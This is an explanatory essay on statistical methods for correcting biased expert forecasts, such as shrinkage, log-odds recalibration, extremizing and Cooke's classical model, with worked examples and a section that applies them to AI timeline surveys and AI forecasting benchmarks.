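The early COVID-19 surveys show how badly a multiplier can fail. Forecasts in the first four surveys were 51% too low on average, which suggests multiplying later forecasts by 1/0.49, or about 2.04. But forecasts in the other nine surveys were already 2.5% too high on average, so the multiplier would have raised them to an average of 1.025 × 2.04, or about 2.09 times the outcome. This calculation only illustrates the problem, since it uses published averages and doesn't test the multiplier on individual forecasts. The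 averages also don't show the order in which the errors occurred. Cases were still growing fast in late March, so doubling would probably have improved the fifth and sixth forecasts, and an analyst might have come to trust the rule just before it failed.

Nagpal, Tillman and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Consensus*, combine a shift with a multiplier. They assume that some forecasters report α × truth + β on average, so the analyst can recover the truth from (forecast − β)/α. In one of their simulations, α is 0.8 and β is −0.2, so a true value of 5 produces an average forecast of 3.8, which the formula turns back into 5.

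Dividing by 0.8 also enlarges the forecasters' random errors by a quarter. An analyst might therefore do better to drop the biased forecasters than to correct them. If there are n biased and m unbiased forecasters, and the analyst knows α, β and who is biased, correcting beats dropping when

noise variance of biased forecasters / noise variance of unbiased forecasters ≤ (n/m + 2) × α²

With equal numbers and α = 0.8, the limit is 1.92, so the biased forecasters can be considerably noisier than the others and still be worth keeping. With α = 0.5, the limit is 0.75, so they have to be less noisy. Nagpal and colleagues report that a fuller model built on this idea beat a simple average at forecasting influenza and company earnings.

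Even a straight-line correction may not fit an expert's errors. *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models* (Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi, 2020) lets an expert's bias vary with the true value. An expert who overestimates small quantities and underestimates large ones needs a correction that changes sign, because a constant shift would improve the estimates at one end of the range and worsen them at the other.

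The best evidence for a plain shift is still Ban and Mansour's correction of stock market analysts' forecasts. The correction cut errors by about 15% in one share index and 22% in another, when tested on earnings reports that were not used to fit it.

### Why to apply only part of the estimated bias

The average of a few past errors is only a rough estimate of a panel's bias, so subtracting all of it from the next forecast also adds some chance error. Shrinkage reduces this added error by subtracting only a fraction of the average.

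Suppose the panel's true bias B differs from one episode to another, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of t. Within an episode, individual errors scatter around B with a standard deviation of s. The average of n effectively independent errors is then B + e, where e is chance error with variance s²/n. If the analyst subtracts a fraction w of that average, the bias left over is

B − w(B + e) = (1 − w)B − we

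and its expected square is

(1 − w)²t² + w²s²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best fraction:

w = t² / (t² + s²/n)

The weight rises from near 0 to near 1 as biases get larger and the record gets longer and less noisy.

In an invented example, a panel's forecasts of weekly hospital admissions have averaged 20 too low over eight rounds. Neighbouring rounds share so much news that the eight count as four, so n is 4. If s is 20 admissions and t is 10, then s²/n is 400/4 = 100, t² is also 100, and w is 0.5, so the analyst should raise the next forecast by 10 instead of 20. The expected squared bias is 100 without a correction and still 100 with the full correction, because chance error in the estimate adds as much as the correction removes. Half the correction reduces it to 50.

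This calculation assumes that the next round belongs to the same episode. If a new episode has begun, the best weight is c × w, where c is the correlation between the panel's true biases in two different episodes. If c is 0.2, the weight in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the analyst should raise the forecast by only 2. Further rounds of the old episode would help very little, because w can't exceed 1 and so the weight can't exceed 0.2.

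More episodes help much more. With k episodes of equal length, the weight becomes

ct² / (ct² + [(1 − c)t² + s²/n]/k)

Six episodes with the figures above give a weight of 0.4, which is twice what an endless record of a single episode could justify.

An analyst with only one episode cannot estimate t or c from the panel's own data, because the record contains a single value of B, and one value has no spread. The analyst has to borrow t and c from similar panels or guess them, and should then report the corrected forecast under several guesses.

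Shrinkage would have reduced the overestimation in the COVID-19 case. With a weight of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, the multiplier falls from 2.04 to its square root, 1.43, and the later forecasts would have averaged about 46% too high. With a weight of 0.1, the multiplier falls to 1.07 and the average overestimate to about 10%. Both weights are invented, but the smaller one is closer to what four surveys from the start of one epidemic could support.

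### Recalibrating probabilities

Adding a constant to a probability can push it above 100% or below zero. Analysts avoid this by working with odds. A probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 75% has odds of 3 to 1, and the logarithm of the odds can take any value. The usual correction is a straight line:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Researchers have widely used this line to undo distortions in individual forecasts, as *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022) notes. They estimate a and b from past forecasts and outcomes, usually by choosing the values that would have given those forecasts the best score.

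The constant a moves every probability in the same direction, so it corrects a tendency to put the chance of "yes" too high or too low. The slope b corrects underconfidence when it is above 1, by moving probabilities away from 50%, and overconfidence when it is below 1, by moving them towards 50%.

| Original probability | Odds doubled (a = 0.69, b = 1) | More extreme (a = 0, b = 2) | Less extreme (a = 0, b = 0.5) |
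|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 1% | 25% |
| 30% | 46% | 16% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 82% | 84% | 60% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% | 75% |

Fifty per cent is often the wrong centre for adjusting forecasts. Suppose a type of event happens 10% of the time, and an overconfident expert gives it a 40% chance based on weak evidence. The rule in the last column would raise the 40% to 45%, although the expert's forecast is probably already too high. Kahn (2004), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, instead stretches or shrinks the forecast's distance from a base rate. Halving the distance in log odds between 40% and the 10% base rate gives 21%.

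Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, applied the method to 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 Canadian government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability from a nine-point scale, and outside experts judged the outcomes. The analysts put 94% of the forecasts on the right side of 50%. Their average probability almost exactly matched the share of events that happened, so the forecasts needed no overall shift up or down. But the analysts were too cautious, and more so on harder questions.

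Mandel and Barnes tried slopes from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the best calibration. It cut the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. They also tried a version that analysts could use with the existing scale, in which 60% becomes 75%, 75% becomes 90% and 90% becomes 100%. This version cut the gap to 4.6 points.

An agency should expect smaller gains than these, because Mandel and Barnes chose the slope and measured the improvement on the same forecasts. Miscalibration contributed only 0.016 to the analysts' Brier score of 0.074, so recalibration would have lowered the score to about 0.060. Changing 90% forecasts to 100% is also risky, because it improves the expected Brier score only if more than 95% of those events happen.

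The underconfidence may be fairly stable, though. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, found it again in 2,013 intelligence forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". This supports a slope above 1 for such forecasts, but not specifically 2.2. Mandel and Barnes advise other agencies to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme. Political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock were overconfident, and a slope of 2.2 would have made their forecasts worse.

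Ranges need a similar correction when they are too narrow. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a Bayesian model for experts who state percentiles, such as the 5th, 50th and 95th. A simple version multiplies each percentile's distance from the median by a constant. If past outcomes have landed 1.5 times as far from the median as an expert's ranges implied, a range of 80 to 130 around a median of 100 becomes 70 to 145. When the record is short, the analyst should shrink this constant too, towards the value typical of similar experts.

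### When a pooled probability is too cautious

Averaging the forecasts of well-calibrated experts can produce a probability that is too close to the middle, because averaging ignores the fact that the experts know different things. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and asks for the probability of two heads. One forecaster sees only the first coin and another sees only the second. Each says 50% after seeing heads and 0% after seeing tails, which is perfectly calibrated. If both see heads, the average is 50%, although two heads are certain. If only one sees heads, the average is 25%, although two heads are impossible.

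Extremizing corrects for this by pushing a pooled probability away from 50%, which is the same as using a slope above 1. In Kahn's model, with N equally good experts and a base rate of 50%, the right slope to apply to their average log odds is

b = Nκ / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here κ is the slope that would calibrate a single expert, so it is below 1 for an overconfident expert. The correlation ρ measures how similar the experts' log odds are among events with the same outcome. ρ is high when the experts rely on the same information or share the same mistakes.

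Suppose two calibrated experts give an event 70% and 80%. If ρ is zero, their evidence is independent and b is 2, so the pooled probability is 90%, higher than either expert's own. If ρ is 0.95, the second expert adds almost no information, b is 1.03, and the pooled probability is 76%. When experts share information, adding more of them raises b only up to a limit, which is 2 for κ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. If the experts are also overconfident, with κ = 0.5, the limit is 1, and the analyst shouldn't extremize a large panel's forecast. With ρ = 0.8 and κ = 0.5, b falls to about 0.6 in a large panel, and the analyst needs to move the pooled probability towards 50%.

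Extremizing is also harmful when a low probability comes from a base rate and not from evidence about the particular event. If ten experts all say 5% because such events happen 5% of the time, their agreement adds no information, yet a slope of 2 would cut the forecast to 0.3%. Extremizing also does harm when the panel has a directional bias, because it pushes forecasts further in the wrong direction. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave a 9.3% chance to the score AI later reached on the MATH benchmark. A slope of 2 would have reduced this to 1%.

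The largest tests of these methods come from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of people for a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the research arm of the US intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. In *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series*, Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by 2,365 people on 166 yes-or-no questions. They split the questions into ten groups and tested the correction on each group after estimating it from the other nine.

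| Method | Brier score, averaged over days | Brier score, averaged over questions |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average of forecasts | 0.111 | 0.102 |
| Statistical model without recalibration | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Statistical model with recalibration | 0.096 | 0.082 |

The recalibrated model's score was 14–20% lower (better) than the moving average's, but most of that gain came from the statistical model. Recalibrating and allowing for differences in self-rated expertise accounted for a further 4–8%. The pooled forecasts were underconfident at every level of expertise, but least so among people who rated themselves most expert. One would expect this if the least informed forecasters stay closest to 50%.

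Satopää and colleagues also tried a more flexible version that estimated the correction and the pooled forecasts together. It was well calibrated on the questions used to fit it but overconfident on new ones, a typical sign of overfitting. The simpler version avoided this problem, although the test was easier than real forecasting. For most test questions, the other nine groups included later questions from the same two years, whereas an analyst in 2011 would have had only earlier ones.

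### Bias, information and noise

A poor Brier score can come from one-sided error, random error or a lack of information, and shifting the forecasts fixes only the one-sided error. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to estimate the size of each. It also uses a game with two coins, where the event is that both land heads. A forecaster who sees the first coin and says 50% or 0% has partial information but no bias or noise. A forecaster who sees it but wrongly believes that heads come up 60% of the time is biased, because they say 60% or 0% and average 30% for an event that happens 25% of the time. A forecaster who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first coin also says 50% or 0%. Their average is right, but their forecasts vary only with noise, because the toss they saw has no connection to the outcome.

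For real events, the model treats the outcome as depending on a hidden number Z*, the sum of everything that bears on the event, which happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster responds to a personal estimate, Z. With Z* scaled to have a variance of 1,

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The method needs many questions because it can't separate the three with only one. It also assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, since they would otherwise remove them.

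The researchers applied the model to Good Judgment Project forecasts made 30 days before each question resolved. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Such changes happened about 19% of the time, and most groups gave them too high a probability. People without training or teammates had an estimated bias of 0.46, which would lead someone who knew only the base rate to say about 33% instead of 19%. Superforecasters had almost no bias.

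Removing all noise would have cut the Brier score of the various comparison groups by about half, and removing all bias by roughly a quarter. These are limits calculated from the model, and they apply to individuals' forecasts. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Bias may therefore make up a larger share of the error in a panel's average than in its members' forecasts, which gives an analyst more reason to correct the average.

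The two kinds of error can also require opposite corrections to confidence. Random error makes individual forecasts too extreme, so a single expert's forecasts may need a slope below 1. Averaging removes much of that noise but combines the experts' separate information poorly, so the panel's average may need a slope above 1. Applying a slope estimated from individual records to the average could therefore make the average worse.

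### Conditions for carrying a correction over

A correction has to be estimated from past questions of the same kind, with outcomes coded in the same direction. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters generally gave change too high a probability, which suggests lowering such probabilities. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave too low a probability to large AI advances that did occur. Applying the downward correction learned from questions about elections and wars would have made those AI forecasts less accurate, even though some superforecasters may have answered both kinds of question. *Robust Recalibration of Aggregate Probability Forecasts Using Metabeliefs* notes that, in general, performance on questions with known outcomes may not be relevant to the question a decision-maker cares about.

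Past forecasts also have to match the new ones in lead time. In Satopää and colleagues' analysis, the superforecasters were nearly unbiased a month before resolution, but about ten days before it, the average probability they gave to change had fallen below the base rate. The researchers suspect that some were gambling on forecasts of zero to reach the top of the rankings. A correction fitted at either lead time would have been wrong for forecasts made at the other.

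For this adjustment to work, the forecasters and their incentives need to stay much the same. Mandel and Barnes attribute the Canadian analysts' caution partly to having to defend their judgments before sceptical managers and officials, and they note that regular feedback could make the analysts bolder. An agency that gave this feedback and also kept moving the analysts' forecasts closer to 0% or 100% would correct the same fault twice. This could also happen if officials had already learned to read "75%" as "almost certain", so an agency that recalibrates its forecasts has to tell its readers.

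Finally, the correction should already have worked on a later episode than those used to derive it. Ban and Mansour's shift comes closest to meeting this standard, although it was tested only within a single economic expansion. The Good Judgment Project test used separate questions but not a separate period, and Mandel and Barnes had no separate test. If a panel has no second episode yet, an analyst can set the correction rule in advance, publish the corrected and uncorrected forecasts side by side, and compare their accuracy after the next episode.

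## Weighting, training and supplementing the experts

Organisers can test experts who have no forecasting record by asking them questions whose answers are available, or soon will be, and then rely more on those who do well. The best-known method of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s.

### The classical model, step by step

Experts answer the questions the organiser is interested in, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, and a set of seed questions from the same field. For every question, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if the expert is well calibrated.

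Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formulas. Suppose there are N seed questions, and let sⱼ be the share of true answers that fell in interval j and pⱼ the share that should have. The analyst calculates

D = 2N × Σ sⱼ ln(sⱼ / pⱼ)

where an empty interval adds nothing. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. It is a p-value, which the analyst reads from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the answers fit the expert's percentiles well, and a score near 0 means they fit badly.

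The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The analyst chooses a background range for each question and compares the expert's distribution with one spread evenly across it. If interval j takes up a share bⱼ of the background range, then

information = Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / bⱼ)

averaged over the questions. The expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose pooled forecast has the highest product of the two scores.

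In an invented example with ten seed questions, the background range is always 0 to 100. Expert A always answers 20, 50 and 80, and expert B always answers 40, 50 and 60. The true answers are 15, 35, 43, 45, 48, 52, 55, 58, 65 and 70.

| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 57% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 43% |

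Four of the ten answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, but the ranges were so narrow that B still gets 43% of the weight. A cut-off above 0.10 would exclude B. In this case the pool does slightly better with B, because the pool's 90% range narrows from 20–80 to about 21–79 without missing any more answers.

If two of the true answers had been different, 30 instead of 45 and 75 instead of 58, A's scores would be the same, but B would have missed six answers. B's calibration score would fall to 0.002 and B's weight to about 1%. With ten seed questions, one or two answers can determine whether an expert has any influence.

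### Testing the weights on other questions

Early evidence for the classical model came from scoring the weighted pool on the same seed questions that had determined the weights, which overstates its accuracy. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) instead removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and scored the pool on the removed question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce at least nine wins about 21% of the time.

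Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied with a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, set the weights on one half of the questions and scored the pool on the other half, then swapped the halves. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least 20 wins about 0.5% of the time. (Cooke gives 0.12%, which is the chance of more than 20.)

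Cooke also argued that removing one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts get the same weight, so the pool gives tails 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who gets four times the second's weight. The pool then gives tails only 32%, and the analyst tests it on the removed tail. Removing a head causes the opposite error. This is a flaw in Clemen's test, though the example exaggerates its size by using a simpler weighting rule than Cooke's.

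Colson and Cooke then tested 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. They set the weights using about 80% of the seed questions, scored the pool on the rest, and repeated this for every split of that size. Performance weights won in 26 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights won in 42.

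The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, performance weights had a much higher average information score than equal weights, and doubling that score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. But their average calibration score was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54, so an organiser who mainly fears missing the truth might prefer equal weights. The gain also depended on having at least one very good expert. Where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, the performance-weighted pool's combined score was typically 2.1 times the equally weighted pool's, compared with 1.2 times in the other studies.

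Differences between experts could still be due to luck, so Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers within each panel a thousand times. If luck explained all the differences, the experts' real average calibration score should have exceeded 95% of the reshuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

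This shows that some experts are better than others at questions they answer at about the same time, but not that they will still be better years later. In the COVID-19 surveys, where performance varied from week to week, weighting did not significantly help. Individual weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, seven experts each had a weight of 100% on some sets of 13 of those questions and zero on others.

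For point forecasts, the method of combining answers matters more than the weights given to experts. Cooke and colleagues compared three methods on 570 seed questions. Averaging the experts' medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of pooling their whole distributions equally and taking the pool's median, and 1.65 times the error of a pool with performance weights. Pooling distributions thus cut the error by about 32%, and adding weights cut it by only a further 12% or so, even though the weights were tested on the same questions used to set them.

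### Errors that weights cannot remove

Suppose each expert's error has a part b that all the experts share and a part dᵢ of their own. Since the weights add up to one, the error of the weighted average is

b + w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ

Changing the weights affects every term except b. If three experts' forecasts are 30, 25 and 5 too low, the equally weighted average is 20 too low. Giving all the weight to the third expert reduces the error to 5, but no set of weights can reduce it further.

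The calibration score can reveal a shared bias even though the weights can't remove it. Suppose nine of ten true answers fall between an expert's 50th and 95th percentiles and the tenth falls above the 95th. The expert's 90% ranges missed only one answer, as they should, but the calibration score is 0.003 because all the medians were too low. If every expert has this pattern, their scores are equally low and their weights stay equal. The analyst would do better to raise all the forecasts with a correction like those in the previous section.

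Shared errors seem to be large. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels with 698 experts. For each answer, he calculated where the truth fell as a percentile of the expert's distribution. A low percentile means the expert's forecast was too high. The average correlation between experts' percentiles was 0.39. Differences between questions accounted for 40% of the variation and differences between experts for 8%. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, also found in 6,761 forecasts that the questions mattered most.

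If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of experts is worth only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39). Recruiting more people with the same training and reading would do little to improve the average. A fixed shift wouldn't always help either, because shared errors don't all go in the same direction, and experts can all be too high on one question and too low on the next.

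### Training, feedback and discussion

Training can improve the forecasts themselves. The Good Judgment Project found that the way to improve geopolitical forecasts was to select the best forecasters, train people to think in probabilities and put them in teams, according to *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision*. The project assigned people to training at random, so its researchers could separate the effect of training from that of talent. A course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by a modest 6–11% or so compared with no training, which would lower a score of 0.20 to between 0.18 and 0.19.

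Most of the project's questions resolved within a year and concerned subjects such as elections and conflicts. The training encouraged people to start from how often similar events had happened before. This is good advice on most subjects, but it may make forecasts too conservative when progress is unusually fast. Although superforecasters are good at forecasting elections, those in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress even more than the experts did.

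Feedback on past errors works only if experts can act on it before the next forecast. Even regular feedback didn't stop stock market analysts from being biased for years. Feedback on a 20-year forecast comes far too late, so organisers have to ask about intermediate steps. They also need to keep feedback separate from testing. Cooke's method aims to find experts who don't need to learn during the test, because someone who widens their ranges after several misses is no longer answering as they did at the start.

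Structured protocols let experts learn from each other. They differ mainly in how the experts reach a final answer:

- In Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds.
- In IDEA (short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), they answer privately, discuss the differences, answer privately again, and the analyst averages the second answers.
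- In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, they also begin privately, but a facilitator then helps them agree on one distribution that an impartial observer of the discussion might hold.

Discussion helps most when a few experts know something the others don't. Three of the COVID-19 panelists had allowed for the actual number of cases by March 29, and in a discussion they might have persuaded the other 15 or been persuaded by them. IDEA offers some protection against losing a minority view because the analyst can compare the private answers from before and after the discussion. In SHELF, the final distribution alone would not show a minority view that the group had abandoned during discussion.

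In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights had about the same advantage whether experts met as a group or were interviewed individually, so organisers shouldn't assume that a meeting makes seed questions unnecessary, or that seed questions make a meeting unnecessary. If the aim is to measure uncertainty, Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing a questionnaire to many experts and hoping that enough reply. AI Impacts' surveys of thousands of researchers are closer to such a mailing than to an interview.

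### AI systems as comparison forecasters

An organiser could also compare the panel with an AI system, which can answer hundreds of questions cheaply and answer them again on any date. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems against forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. In October 2025, the best system had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. Superforecasters were still ahead in early 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

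The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting tournament open to people and AI systems. In spring 2026, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 participants, but most participants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters, the system was also 33rd, which is below the middle. Metaculus's own professional forecasters were still beating individual AI systems in May.

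By the autumn, specialised systems from companies such as FutureSearch and Mantic had reportedly matched or beaten the top human forecasters on both ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup. If so, AI has again advanced sooner than LEAP's members expected. In early 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the ForecastBench baseline in 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

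Good Judgment warns against reading too much into such a win. The human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to figures helps. The institute also tests several systems every two weeks, so one could eventually pass the human benchmark by luck. All three points are reasonable, although Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in making them.

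For detecting bias, an AI system's accuracy matters less than whether it makes different mistakes from the panel. On questions about AI progress, the two may make the same mistakes. In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters both gave only about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and in September an AI system apparently did. An organiser who had used the AI forecast to check the human one would have been reassured by their agreement, even though both were too low.

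AI systems learn from human writing, and people increasingly forecast with AI help. In an experiment with 991 people, access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24–28% more accurate. If panelists use models similar to the comparison system's, their errors and the system's may become more alike. The organiser can measure this by correlating the two sets of errors on resolved questions. A correlation of 0.39 would mean the system is about as independent of the panelists as another human expert.

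Asking a system to adopt a different outlook doesn't solve the problem. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute say that when they tell a system to assume rapid AI progress, it raises all its AI forecasts without working out what rapid progress would imply for each question.

Conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect the chance of an AI accident, are also difficult. When the institute tested AI systems around 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The institute is now studying related questions in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

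AI systems have no track record on forecasts decades ahead. Researchers can't create one by asking a current model to forecast 2020 as if it were 1995, because the model was trained on text about what happened and can't reliably exclude that knowledge from its forecast. An AI forecast of HLMI is therefore one more opinion alongside the panel's, and agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

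### Seed questions for AI researchers

Weighting AI researchers by their performance on seed questions would at least be better than weighting them by reputation. Cooke wrote in the magazine Resources that how well experts forecast doesn't correlate with their citations or status.

Cooke and colleagues suggest that analysts look for unpublished measurements. For AI researchers, these could include a model's score on a private test, or the time skilled programmers took to complete a new set of tasks. Organisers would have to exclude anyone who might have seen the results, which could rule out many lab employees. They could also add questions that will resolve within a few months, such as the price of renting a particular chip.

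The main difficulty is finding independent questions, as the calibration score requires, because errors on different AI benchmarks tend to be correlated. In a year of rapid progress, the most optimistic researchers would get the highest weights, just as the most optimistic wind experts looked best after costs collapsed. The set should therefore include subjects that can change independently of one another, such as robotics, chip supply, business adoption and public opinion. The organiser should choose the subjects before seeing the answers, since someone who knows them could pick questions that favour one side.

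Even a well-chosen set might reveal little about timelines. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* examines political forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders. Accuracy fell faster over time on subjects where expertise hadn't helped with shorter-range forecasts. There is therefore little reason to trust AI researchers' expertise about 2045 if they can't beat well-informed outsiders on questions about next year. Beating them would justify somewhat more trust in the researchers' longer forecasts, but politics is a distant comparison and many political variables change slowly.

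The AI Digest survey gives more direct but discouraging evidence. Participants who expected HLMI early were about as accurate on one-year questions as those who expected it late, so weights based on such questions would tend to change the balance between early and late dates very little. The weights could still move the panel's date by accident, because the classical model sometimes gives all the weight to one expert, whose date for HLMI would then become the panel's. A safer use of seed questions would be to exclude only the experts who did very badly on them, weight the rest equally, and publish the panel's date with and without the exclusions.

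## Correcting an AI timelines survey step by step

Weighting can't remove an error that most AI researchers share. An analyst who thinks the researchers expect HLMI too late or too early has to move the forecast date. The arithmetic is easy, as AI Impacts' December 2024 survey can illustrate, but any particular size of correction is hard to justify.

### Stretching or shrinking the wait

The combined forecast in the survey reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2042, about 17 years after the respondents answered. To correct it, the analyst multiplies this wait by a factor k, which is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait in past forecasts:

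corrected date = 2025 + 17k

| k | Corrected wait | Corrected date | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 11.4 years | 2036 | Advances take two-thirds as long as researchers expect, and HLMI will too |
| 1 | 17 years | 2042 | Researchers have no lasting bias, or their past errors won't carry over to HLMI |
| 1.5 | 25.5 years | 2050 | Advances take half as long again as researchers expect, and HLMI will too |

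Leaving the date at 2042 therefore also assumes that past forecasts were not consistently too early or too late. Milestone forecasts from the researchers surveyed in 2016 give this some support, since they scored better unchanged than when shifted by a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

The factor applies to the whole forecast, so it can move early dates into the past. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, based on the survey of October 2023. A factor of 0.67 would move that 10% date to about the start of 2026, which has passed without HLMI. The analyst then has to remove the 10% of probability that lies in the past and scale up the rest. The new median is the date at which the shrunken curve reaches 55% (the lost 10% plus half of the remaining 90%), so it is somewhat later than the median given by the factor alone.

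### Counting milestones nobody has reached

To estimate k, the analyst needs milestones with forecast dates. Suppose, using invented figures, that in January 2020 a panel forecast when five milestones would be reached, and the analyst checks those forecasts in January 2026.

| Milestone | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Actual ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 years | 1 year | 0.5 |
| B | 6 years | 4 years | 0.67 |
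| C | 4 years | 5 years | 1.25 |
| D | 4 years | more than 6 years | more than 1.5 |
| E | 10 years | more than 6 years | more than 0.6 |

Scoring only the three milestones that AI has reached biases the result toward early arrivals. It leaves out D, which is already two years overdue. And after six years, a milestone with a forecast wait of ten years can be included only if it arrived at least four years early. The middle ratio for the three reached milestones is 0.67, which makes the panel's forecasts look too late, and applying that ratio would move the HLMI forecast to 2036.

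Survival analysis solves this problem. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, so that their full survival times are unknown. The researchers count each patient as a survivor for as long as they observed that patient. An unreached milestone can be treated like a patient who is still alive, because we know only that the wait for it extends past today.

The analyst works upwards through the ratios:

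- At 0.5, A arrives. It is one of five milestones, so 80% remain unreached.
- At 0.6, E leaves the count, because the analyst doesn't know what happens to it after that.
- At 0.67, B arrives. It is one of the three still in the count, so the unreached share falls to two-thirds of 80%, or 53%.
- At 1.25, C arrives. It is one of the two still in the count, so the share halves to 27%.

The estimate of k is 1.25, where the unreached share first falls below half, and this moves the HLMI forecast to 2046. The same five forecasts look too early when the analyst includes unreached milestones, although they look too late if those milestones are ignored.

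Five milestones are far too few for a reliable estimate. If E arrived in January 2027, its ratio would be 0.7, and the estimate of k would fall from 1.25 to 0.7. The method also assumes that long forecasts have the same pattern of errors as short ones. E gives no information about ratios above 0.6, so the higher ratios come entirely from milestones the panel expected within six years.

### A factor for each group of forecasters

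The choice of average can change the factor too. If one advance takes half as long as forecast and another takes twice as long, the ratios of actual to forecast wait are 0.5 and 2. They average 1.25, which would mean that progress is slower than forecast. But the speeds relative to the forecast are 2 and 0.5, which also average 1.25, and that would mean progress is faster. Averaging the logarithms avoids the contradiction and gives a factor of 1 either way.

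As a real example, Lifland and Kokotajlo measured the pace of progress relative to the AI 2027 scenario. This pace is 1/k, so their estimate of 65% corresponds to a k of about 1.5. Their main averages ranged from 58% to 66%, but the median over individual predictions was 84%, so k could be anywhere from about 1.7 down to 1.2. Applied to a wait of 17 years, these values would give dates from 2054 to 2045.

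By measuring pace, an analyst can use a benchmark score as evidence before it reaches its forecast value. If a score was forecast to rise by 20 points in a year and rose by 10, the analyst can estimate the delay without waiting for the other 10.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also used the 65% pace to adjust the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expect growth in computing power for training and in the human workforce to slow, which would delay progress further unless AI's own contribution to research made up for it.

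These factors are weak evidence about the researchers in AI Impacts' survey, because different forecasters make different errors. Todd suggests that AI company leaders' six-month forecasts tended to come true in six to 18 months, a factor of one to three. LEAP's experts expected much slower progress on FrontierMath than occurred, so their factor on that test is below one. Applying the company leaders' factor would move the researchers' date later, while applying the factor from LEAP's FrontierMath forecasts would move it earlier.

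### Has AI solved a famous mathematics problem?

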